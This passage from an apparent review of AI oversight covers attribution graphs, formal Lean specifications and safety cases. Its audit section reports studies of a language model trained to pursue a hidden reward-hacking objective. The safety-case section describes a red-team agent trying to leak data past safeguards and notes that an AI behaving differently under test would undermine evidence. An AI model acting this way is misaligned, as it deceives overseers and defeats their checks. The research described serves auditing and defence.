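Some participants first watched an introduction to the robot's main components and what they can and can't do. Some saw a live display of the robot's state beside each video, with boxes around the markers, recognised speech in green or red, and an icon for the current action. One group got both and another got neither.

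People who had both the introduction and the display explained significantly more of the failures than each of the other three groups. Neither helped significantly on its own. People with only the display seemed to do worse on two of the failures than people with neither, but these differences could easily be due to chance. A red speech bubble doesn't help much if the viewer doesn't know that the robot accepts only fixed sentences. The result agrees with the experiment on business process diagrams, where only trained readers gained much.

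The robot always announced that something had gone wrong, so participants had to explain failures but never detect them. The display also came directly from a simple program whose states its designers knew. An equivalent display for the invoice agent would show which database search the agent had run, but the language model that chose the search has no such list of states to display.

### Building a graph of a language model's internals

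Researchers try to fill this gap with an attribution graph, a node-link diagram of the internal features that contributed to one output. A well-studied example starts from the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model should complete with "Austin". In simplified form, the graph looks like this:

```
"Dallas"  ──→  Texas  ────────┐
                              ├──→  say "Austin"  ──→  Austin
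"capital" ──→  say a capital ─┘
```

The diagram of boxes and arrows suggests that the model first works out the state and then recalls its capital. Making the diagram takes several steps of simplification and interpretation, and each one could mislead an auditor.

A single number inside a language model usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often replace part of the model's computation with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature responds to one concept, such as Texas. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) works with graphs built from such features, in which the replacement model also holds attention fixed. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words.

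An auditor might forget that the graph describes this replacement and not the original. Freezing attention also omits information from the graph. If the invoice agent paid a forged invoice because it attended to the supplier's name and not the order number, the graph could show what the agent did with the name but not why it attended to it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids replacing the features by using the model's own neurons, but it still simplifies the calculation of how one neuron influences another.

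Researchers name a feature node by looking at the text that activates the feature, and the name can be wrong. Birardi and Paulo describe a feature that looked like a detector for "is" because it responded to that word in the Dallas prompt. In other prompts it also responded to "the" and "as", and all of these words came just before "capital". The feature was helping the model to say "capital", so an auditor who had looked only at the Dallas prompt would have named it wrongly.

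**The weighted links.** The thickness of an arrow shows how strongly one item influences another. Arora and colleagues calculate a neuron's contribution to the output as its activity multiplied by a gradient, which is how fast the output score changes as the activity changes:

contribution = m × ∂y/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activity and y is the output score. A similar calculation gives the links between neurons. This takes much less compute than changing each neuron in turn and rerunning the model, but it assumes that the effect is linear.

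*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) analyses what happens when a straight-line estimate is inaccurate, for the closely related task of estimating the effect of changing a component. In an invented example, the output score is 4a − a², where a is the component's activity, and a rises from 1 to 3. The gradient at the start is 2, so the straight-line estimate of the change in score is 2 × 2 = 4. But the score is 3 both before and after, so the real effect is zero. A diagram that used thicker arrows for larger estimated effects would therefore give this component a thick arrow even though changing it made no difference.

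Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding half the curvature multiplied by the square of the change. The curvature here is −2, so the correction is ½ × (−2) × 2² = −4, which brings the estimate to the right answer of zero. They also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. Here the score is 1, which means the error may be as large as the estimate. The correction is exact here only because the formula is so simple, but in one large model a version with five smaller steps reduced the error by 82%. They do not establish how much curvature the artificial features in many attribution graphs would add.

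Even a short factual prompt can produce a graph with 600 to 5,000 features, so researchers prune it to the most influential ones. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), one threshold left about 585 features in a graph and a stricter one left 40 to 80. Using the stricter threshold, the paper's software looked for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in graphs for 100 questions about capitals, and found a group of features for it in 97. In two of the others, it missed features that were there, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none. An auditor who sees no group of features for a step therefore can't conclude that the model skipped it.

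Someone then has to sort the remaining features into groups and name the groups, which can take a researcher one or two hours per graph. For the Dallas prompt, human annotators had put 21 features into five groups. According to Birardi and Paulo, only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed through these features. Their software put 458 features into eight groups, which raised the share to 53%. The human version would be easier to read, but a reader could easily mistake it for the whole explanation.

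Grouping features can also hide differences in their effects. Arora and colleagues found that features with similar triggers often push the output in opposite directions. When they applied a standard grouping method to their data, 14.4% of the pairs of features that shared a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 0.1% for the method they chose. With the standard method, an auditor might see a group labelled "Texas" and not realise that some of its features make "Austin" less likely.

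Arora and colleagues tested labels by asking a language model to predict from them how each group would behave. They then correlated the predictions with the real values.

| What the label should predict | Human labels | Machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Which words trigger the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| How the group affects the output | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The human labels did worse than the machine labels at conveying a group's effects, which is what an auditor most needs to know. But the test may favour machine labels, because the software chose the highest-scoring label from several candidates and another language model read them. A label that helps a language model make predictions may not help a person notice a fault.

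### Audits of models with hidden flaws

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a flaw they knew nothing about. Samuel Marks and colleagues describe the test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first trained a language model on documents about supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors, and it began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly.

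Four teams investigated the model without knowing this. Three had access to its internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send it prompts, and failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke odd behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into features that people can try to name.

This was a realistic test of error detection, but it can't show what the interpretability tools added, because the three teams that had them also had the training data. There were also only four teams. If three were going to succeed regardless of their access, there was still a one-in-four chance that the team with prompts alone would be the one to fail.

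Since then, AI agents have done much of the work of examining models. Later in 2025, Anthropic gave an agent the same kind of puzzle, with tools for chatting with the model, analysing data and examining internal features. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42%. These figures measure how well an agent used a set of tools, so they provide little evidence about whether a person would have understood the same features.

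*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models for comparing auditing tools, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent again did the auditing. Some tools produced useful evidence when tested separately but did not help the agent find more flaws. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the audited model. This suggests that AI agents, at least, should try better prompting before assuming they need access to a model's internals.

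Attribution graphs may help auditors decide where to look. Patel and colleagues had software label graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, and a language model chose ten for people to review. The reviewers judged two interesting. In one, the model being studied continued a sentence about a highway with "Fork", and features related to rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model seems to have been preparing to name a river. This example reveals something about how the model works, but nobody had planted a flaw, so Patel and colleagues could not measure how often reviewers would find one.

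Arora and colleagues came closer to an audit when they used their software on a prompt that made a model give harmful medical advice. They found groups of neurons responsible for the advice and could change the model's behaviour by adjusting them. But they already knew about the fault and were looking for its cause.

None of this work compares auditors who have a circuit diagram with equally skilled auditors who don't. Anthropic's teams differed in much more than their diagrams, and the 2026 papers on labelling evaluate their graphs by label scores and by changing the model's features. These studies leave open whether a person with an attribution graph catches more faults or just feels more confident that they understand the model.

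### Whether the diagram matches the model

A clear diagram that gave an auditor the wrong cause would be worse than no diagram. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right and that their methods made the results impossible to compare. An auditor who had read only one of the first two studies would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

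The most direct check of a diagram is to change the features in it and see whether the model's output changes as the diagram implies. Birardi and Paulo weakened the group of features for one state and strengthened the group for another. If the groups were right, the model should then name the second state's capital. It did so for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 4.2% when features were chosen by their influence alone and 0.7% when they were chosen at random.

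These results are good evidence that the groups are related to the capitals, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses the groups as the diagram suggests. The researchers tried up to seven combinations of groups for each pair and, where necessary, adjusted the strength of the change until one worked. They did the same with the random features, so the comparison is fair, but strongly amplifying a feature can produce an effect that it does not have at its usual level. The method also worked less well on other subjects, such as the first names of painters, where it succeeded for 18.9% of pairs.

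Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that a successful test of this kind doesn't by itself establish a cause. Researchers also have to assume, for example, that they have found every route by which the model produces the behaviour, and that their intervention has not activated a normally dormant route. In a study they cite, changing what looked like the right part of a model's activity had the expected effect. A diagram based on that test alone would have looked well supported, but changing a different part had the same effect.

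Lin and Liu also review how often researchers state such assumptions. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on these assumptions, and five treated a test score as evidence of a cause without discussing what else would have to be true. Lin and Liu report the same absence in a further 30 papers, but this result is weak because the two people who classified those papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen whether there was such a section. Lin and Liu chose the first ten papers deliberately, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole field.

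The choice of features is another assumption. Lin and Liu describe an experiment in which researchers trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. Two auditors using different sizes could therefore draw different boxes for the same computation without either making a mistake.

Many researchers measure a diagram's faithfulness by disabling every component outside it and checking whether the model still behaves the same way. They may disable the components by setting their values to zero, replacing them with averages, or copying them from a different input. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that this choice can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. They recommend reporting several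 checks, since a single faithfulness score may depend mostly on how it was calculated.

Lan and colleagues list common mistakes in this research along with ways to expose them. Applied to a circuit diagram, the advice of the two papers comes to this:

| What could be wrong | Check |
|---|---|
| The diagram fits only the examples shown | Test it on altered and unseen inputs, and report the failures |
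| The method would produce a convincing diagram of anything | Run it on a model with random weights |
| The features merely accompany the behaviour | Change them and see whether the behaviour changes |
| The result depends on how the test removes the rest of the model | Repeat the test with other ways of removing it |

The check with random weights matters because high scores for feature labels alone can't show that a diagram has captured anything the model learned. Birardi and Paulo cite research in which automatic label scores were similar for trained models and for models with random weights, which have learned nothing.

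An auditor of the invoice agent would need the first check most, because an attribution graph explains only one output. A graph of one correct payment might show a strong link from the order number to the decision to pay, and pass every other check in the table. The agent could still rely on the supplier's name when the order number is missing. The auditor would have to test this by removing the order number from some invoices and seeing whether the agent pays them, which doesn't require a graph.

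## Records and interviews from formal mathematics and safety engineering

Mathematicians and safety engineers review formal documents as part of their work, often over months. Some have published the mistakes they found or described how they check. These accounts lack control groups, but they come from people who know the notation and have time to read it.

### The machine checks the proof and people check the statement

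Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that this guarantees only that the formal statement is proved, so people still have to check that the statement means what its author intended. Mathematicians call one that doesn't a misformalisation.

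A single letter can cause one. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtraction on them stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Suppose someone wants to prove that the invoice agent never pays more than an order allows, and writes that the balance never falls below zero:

```
theorem never_overspent (order paid : ℕ) :
    0 ≤ order - paid := Nat.zero_le _
```

ℕ means that both amounts are natural numbers, and the text after `:=` is the proof. Lean accepts the proof, but the theorem holds for any two amounts. If the agent pays 7,200 euros against an order for 5,000, Lean computes the balance as 0 and the theorem is still true. If the amounts were integers (ℤ) instead, the statement would be false and Lean would reject any proof of it. A reader who assumes ordinary arithmetic has no reason to question the ℕ.

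This division of labour lets people trust proofs that nobody could read. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge developed with the AI model Claude and announced in November 2026, has about 17.4 million lines. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) describes how the Lean community checked it. Independent checkers replayed the proof, and software compared the statement and its underlying definitions with the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. People had written and reviewed that version before the proof existed. An overseer who receives a new specification from an AI agent usually has no such reference to compare it with.

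### Fifty theorems from the Annals of Mathematics

The most careful record of misformalisation comes from Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), who were trying to avoid it. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, they spent ten months writing 50 statements in Lean by hand, each the main result of a paper published in this leading journal since 2020. Mathematicians with experience of Lean then reviewed every statement in depth, looking for wrong edge cases, missing conditions and misreadings of the paper.

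After that review, the team had two AI models audit each file in three rounds, and checked the models' findings by hand.

| What the AI audit found | Statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing of mathematical significance | 32 |
| A mistake in the formalisation | 11 |
| A missing assumption in the published paper | 7 |

Experts had therefore left mistakes in more than a fifth of the statements after carefully writing and reviewing them. The paper does not say how many mistakes the manual review had already caught, so nobody can calculate what share the reviewers found. The sample also leans towards easy cases, because 36 of the 50 statements needed only definitions that Mathlib already had.

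The theorem in each of the seven papers was false as printed, usually because of a trivial case. Manjul Bhargava's theorem about random polynomials fails for polynomials of degree 2, and another theorem holds only if a certain set is not empty. Specialists assume such conditions without thinking, so the journal's referees may have noticed the gaps and not minded.

Other projects have had similar results. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, formalised part of the theory of machine learning and found unstated assumptions in standard textbooks. Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, had AI agents formalise 20 papers on economics and computation, 14 of them his own. He found no fatal mistakes, but he did find several unstated assumptions and some true theorems with faulty proofs.

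These benefits of formal notation came from writing a formal version, trying to prove it, or having an AI model test it, so they are weak evidence that a person who only reads the formal version will notice what is missing.

By 2 October 2026, outside teams had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* statements. Each proof rules out one kind of misformalisation, a false formal statement, but the statement could still be weaker than the original, as `never_overspent` shows.

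### Fixes and audits in larger collections

Formal Conjectures is a public collection of open problems and known theorems in Lean. Browning and colleagues report that on 2 October 2026 it held 3,604 statements and had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. The project's own paper, *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026), reports 7,559 statements and 291 corrected misformalisations. Its statement count is higher partly because it includes 2,752 tests and supporting facts that the project's website hides by default. The two counts of fixes may follow different rules. The first pair of figures gives 14 fixes per 100 statements and the second gives 4, so neither is a dependable error rate.

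The project's classification of its 291 cases is more informative.

| Source of the misformalisation | Cases |
|---|---|
| The author misstated part of the source, for example by dropping a condition | 140 |
| The author overlooked how Lean represents something, such as subtraction stopping at zero | 103 |
| The source relied on a convention that it did not state | 23 |
| The problem had changed as people repeated it in print | 15 |
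| The author misjudged how Lean reads a piece of syntax, such as brackets | 9 |
| The source contained a mathematical error | 1 |

The mistakes in the second and fifth rows, which make up 38% of the cases, come from Lean's own conventions. An author writing ordinary mathematical prose could not have made them. Formal notation can therefore introduce new errors while it removes ambiguity, and a reviewer needs to know the language well to see them.

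Humans review every contribution to Formal Conjectures, but many of the errors are found afterwards. AI provers regularly try to prove or disprove the statements, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalisations. For example, a three-line proof of a famous open problem probably means that the statement is wrong. The project also includes simple test statements to catch definitions that fail on easy cases.

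Firsching and colleagues also report a direct audit of 100 statements that the project had frozen as a benchmark. It found that 14 were unfaithful to their source, which they call a lower bound. Seven had changed in meaning but were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. The three weak statements are the most dangerous for an overseer, because a proof of one looks like success.

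In June 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran a wider search, using software they wrote to scan 13 versions of five collections that researchers use to test AI provers. The software raised 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems and could prove that 398 of them identified real faults. Half of those 398 came from a single collection and involved axioms, which are statements that a file assumes without proof. The versions overlap, so the totals count some faults several times. Most of the other warnings concern risky patterns, such as division without a condition that the divisor isn't zero, and some of these are false alarms.

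The scan could not detect every kind of fault. In one textbook exercise, for example, the vector space is finite-dimensional, but the Lean version leaves out this condition. The code contains no suspicious pattern, so a reviewer has to compare the code with the exercise to find the omission.

### Undiscovered errors and missing comparisons

Counts of fixes depend on how hard people look for errors. A collection with many fixes may have more errors than another, or better auditors, and neither count includes errors that nobody has found. The records also omit correct statements that human reviewers wrongly questioned, so they can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate.

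They also don't include readers of ordinary prose. If the *Annals* team had written and reviewed 50 careful English paraphrases instead, the AI audit might have found mistakes in five of them or in twenty. The 11 flawed statements show that experts reviewing formal text can miss errors, but not whether the notation made their review better or worse.

### AI models as judges of faithfulness

Researchers have measured AI reviewers more thoroughly than human ones. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked two models to look for six kinds of fault in 92 problems whose faults were already known. One model, GPT-5.2, found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. These figures and its overall accuracy of 54.6% imply that it also gave warnings in about half of the cases where the fault was absent, which gives a d′ of about 1.3.

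Newer models still differ in how strictly they judge whether a Lean statement matches a claim. Mickus and Petkevičius cite LeanTrail, a tool that matches papers with Lean code. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged that a Lean statement fully captured a claim, it was wrong 17.9% of the time because the statement was weaker than the claim. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the faithful statements. A judge like GPT-6 Sol would suit a team that has time for a person to check every rejected statement. The more lenient judge would save the team time but let some weakened specifications through.

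The *Annals* audit shows this arrangement working well. The models pointed to possible problems, and mathematicians who knew the papers decided which were real.

### Tools that narrow what people must read

Human attention is the main limit on this work. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) estimate that they would need months to fully review what their AI agents produced within a few weeks. Several tools are therefore meant to reduce the reading to the parts that only a person can judge.

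The software in *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) draws a dependency graph in which every theorem and definition in a project is a point, with a line to each item it uses. It then removes the lines that come from proofs of theorems, because the kernel has already checked those proofs, and keeps the lines that come from statements and definitions. Any item the reader can still reach from the main theorem by following the remaining lines could change that theorem's meaning.

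```
main theorem ── statement ──→ definition A ──→ definition B    read
      │
      └──────── proof ──────→ lemma 1 ───────→ lemma 2         skip
```

For a theorem about Brownian motion, the random movement of particles, this cut the list from 227 items to 14. The average reduction was 99% in a project on the prime number theorem but only 27% in a cryptography project, because most of the cryptography project consists of definitions, which people have to read. A specification for an AI system might well be more like the cryptography project.

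Yanahama and Sannai did not measure how long people took or how many mistakes they found. The percentages may also overstate the tool's benefit, since an experienced Lean reader would skip the proofs anyway. The tool probably helps such a reader mainly by tracing the definitions, because overlooking one could hide a misformalisation. The saving comes from calculating what to skip, and a plain list of the 14 items would provide most of it without a graph.

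The review dashboard in Garg's project shows each statement from a paper beside its Lean version and an AI model's translation of the Lean back into ordinary mathematics. The model does not see the paper, so it can't just repeat what the author intended. If the paper's statement covers the first 30 steps and the Lean version covers the first 10, the back-translation should have 10. The reviewer compares two pieces of mathematical prose and records whether they match.

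Garg reports that people have used the dashboard only sparsely, so there is no measured effect on reviewers. He also describes statements that remain hard to check despite the layout. One, that a function is convex, relies on a definition from elsewhere in the library, which a reader who approves the statement has to trust. Another defines Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options, in a few lines of Lean. Garg admits that he can't easily tell whether those lines are right, although he works in the field. He wrote none of the project's Lean code. Like many overseers, he knows the subject, but a program wrote the specification in a language he reads with difficulty.

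Progress displays can mislead even people who read Lean. Mickus and Petkevičius audited a joint project on fast multiplication, whose website labels each target "Proved" or "Open". Five of the ten targets were labeled "Proved", but two of those proofs covered only particular numerical cases of the general claim. In a separate session, an AI agent produced 21 correct theorems, none of them on the path to the open target. Someone watching the count of proved items would have seen steady progress. One person did the whole audit, and another might have classified some of the targets differently.

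### LeanSide keeps the code in the background

LeanSide lets people benefit from Lean without reading it. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built it for a university linear algebra course. A student writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and AI models translate each step into Lean and try to prove it. Another model then turns the Lean statement back into prose without seeing what the student wrote. The student sees this prose beside the original step, with a green mark if Lean verified it.

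The students therefore had to judge whether the system's translation matched what they meant, as any overseer of a formal specification must. In 23 sessions, they agreed with experts on 87% of the steps that LeanSide had translated faithfully and 83% of those it had not. If these count as a false alarm rate of 13% and a hit rate of 83%, d′ is about 2.1. Palod's participants, who judged answers to science problems, reached a d′ of at most 0.57.

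The task favoured the students in two ways. They were comparing a sentence with their own idea, whereas an overseer often has to work out what somebody else meant. The researchers also asked them about each translation, which made them check it. The 83% is a rough figure because the experts found only 40 unfaithful steps. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether students would have done better or worse with a human tutor or an ordinary chatbot.

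LeanSide's translations were less reliable when students had made mistakes. It mistranslated about 19% of incorrect steps, compared with 2% of correct ones. A common reason was that a student's small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, produced Lean code that would not run, and the software corrected the slip to make it run. Some students found their error by noticing that the verified version differed from theirs.

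Other students overlooked the difference because of the green mark. They went first to the steps with error messages and sometimes never compared a green step with what they had written. LeanSide prompted them to confirm every translation before submitting, but most did this only at the end, when an early mistranslation could already have misled them. Green marks beside verified rules on an overseer's dashboard would probably have the same effect.

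At the end of each session, the researchers showed students the Lean code for one of their steps and explained the basic syntax. Twenty of the 23 said it was useful to know the code existed, but that they learned nothing they needed from reading it. One said, "I trust the system more because I know there is code behind". The other three learned something from the plain-language comments in the code.

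That remark fits the sceptics' view that formal notation can increase the trust of people who get no information from it. Here the extra trust was largely justified, because Lean had checked the verified steps. But a panel of meaningless code would have given the student the same reason to feel reassured.

### Safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety engineers have no proof-checking kernel to check these arguments. Developers of railway signals, nuclear plants and cars prepare safety cases to satisfy regulations or technical standards. Many draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly and others developed at the University of York in the 1990s.

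| Element | Shape | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim that the argument must support |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the author splits a goal into smaller ones |
| Solution | Circle | A piece of evidence |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | A definition or limit that applies to a claim |
| Assumption or justification | Oval marked A or J | Something taken as true, or a reason for a choice |
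| Undeveloped | Small diamond | A goal that still needs support |

An arrow with a solid head leads from a claim to whatever supports it, and an arrow with a hollow head leads to its context. In outline, a case for the invoice agent might look like this:

```
Goal 1: The agent makes only valid payments
├─ Context: "valid" means matched to an order and,
│           above 5,000 euros, approved by a manager
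└─ Strategy: argue over each condition
   ├─ Goal 2: Every payment has a matching order
   │  └─ Solution: comparison of payments with orders
   └─ Goal 3: Every payment above 5,000 euros has approval
      └─ Solution: comparison of payments with approvals
```

Unlike a Lean proof, a GSN diagram is only partly formal. Its shapes and arrows have defined meanings, but the text inside the shapes is ordinary English. Software can detect a goal with no evidence beneath it, but it can't check whether the evidence supports the goal. For example, the diagram would look the same if the comparison with orders covered only one quiet week in August.

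The outline keeps every link of the drawn version because the argument is a simple tree. A drawing should help more when one piece of evidence supports several distant claims. The NASA researcher C. Michael Holloway has proposed text-based formats for safety arguments for readers who dislike diagrams, and these can express the same structure.

An experiment on whether GSN helps reviewers would need to plant the same flaws in a diagram, an indented outline and ordinary prose. Labunets and colleagues compared diagrams and tables of security risks, but tested only comprehension.

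### How practitioners gain confidence

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, which include safety cases and similar arguments about security. The methods they mentioned most were review by colleagues, searching for reasons the argument might be wrong, and comparison with checklists. They preferred these to methods that calculate a number for confidence. The obstacles they named to using any of these methods included extra work, poor guidance and results that depend on who interprets them.

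The researchers recruited from their own professional networks, so the 19 interviewees may not be typical. Interviews can show what engineers do and believe, but they don't measure how many flaws engineers catch. An engineer who trusts peer review may be right, or may never have learned what the reviewers missed.

The practitioners had good reason to be wary of the numerical methods. Some of these treat the diagram as a network of probabilities. The analyst rates each piece of evidence, and a formula uses the ratings to calculate a figure for the top claim. Diemert and colleagues describe how Patrick Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the published examples of several such methods. They mostly failed, or found that the methods gave implausible results. A figure such as 0.97 for a safety case's top claim may therefore look precise but not be a sound basis for a decision.

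### Confirmation bias and fallacies in real cases

The most serious objection to safety cases is that their purpose invites confirmation bias, because authors start from the claim that a system is safe and look for evidence to support it. Diemert and colleagues say that this bias has contributed to severe accidents.

The best-known example is the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case missed the danger, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the type was safe because it had flown for decades. He also warned that GSN and similar techniques can lead authors to assume the conclusion and then collect support for it. One disaster can't show how often that happens, and a safety case in prose could have failed for the same reason.

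Reviewers have also found faulty reasoning in cases that did not end in an accident. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues (2006) surveyed real safety arguments and classified the fallacies such arguments can contain, including circular reasoning, missing key evidence and misleading language. As in the argument about the chairs, a diagram should help reviewers spot circular reasoning but not missing evidence. A writer can still hide circular reasoning by wording the same claim in two ways, and the diagram won't show that a word such as "valid" changes meaning between two boxes.

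One response is to put objections into the diagram. Engineers call them defeaters, and recent versions of GSN and several other notations have a way to draw them. For the invoice agent, a reviewer might attach this to Goal 1:

```
Goal 1: The agent makes only valid payments
└─ Defeater: two payments may use the same order
   └─ Answer: the bank rejects a second payment for an order
```

Some methods then count the answered objections, or defeaters, so an argument with good answers to three of its four defeaters scores "three out of four". Researchers disagree about what the count means. Some think an answered objection only returns the argument to where it stood before anyone raised it, while others think surviving the objection makes the claim more credible. Under either view, an author could improve the count by adding objections that are easy to answer.

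Defeaters prompt the reader to look for failure, as the participant in the temporal logic experiment did by imagining a robot that wanted to lose. But somebody still has to think of a specific failure, such as the double payment. Diemert and colleagues mention several reports of practitioners using defeaters on real systems to counter confirmation bias, but such reports do not show how many more flaws the practitioners found.

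### Safety cases for advanced AI

AI researchers have begun to adapt safety cases to advanced AI systems. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues outline an argument that a company could safely use an AI agent internally even if the agent tried to leak sensitive data. The main evidence is a test in which a red team builds a version of the agent that tries to leak data past the company's safeguards. Among other things, the argument depends on the red team having brought out the model's full abilities and on the safeguards working as well in real use as in the test.

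A diagram would show that the conclusion rests on these claims, which could help reviewers decide where to spend their time. To judge the claims, reviewers would need to know how the red team worked and what a stronger one might have tried. If the AI system behaved differently during tests, that would also undermine the evidence, and the diagram would not show it.

Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2025) examined the reviewer's task in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They applied an existing assurance method to an argument that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. They found it difficult to put a number on their confidence, but in trying, they found ways to improve the argument. They also proposed having a panel of language models estimate the probability that each of the lowest-level claims is true, using a version of the Delphi method, in which experts compare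 their reasons and revise their estimates.

Such a panel would make the estimates easier to repeat and inspect. Its members might still agree because they share a blind spot. Garg acknowledges this risk in his own project, where the same kind of AI agent writes the Lean code and judges the translation. Planting known flaws in safety cases and counting how many the panel finds would show how far a company could rely on it.
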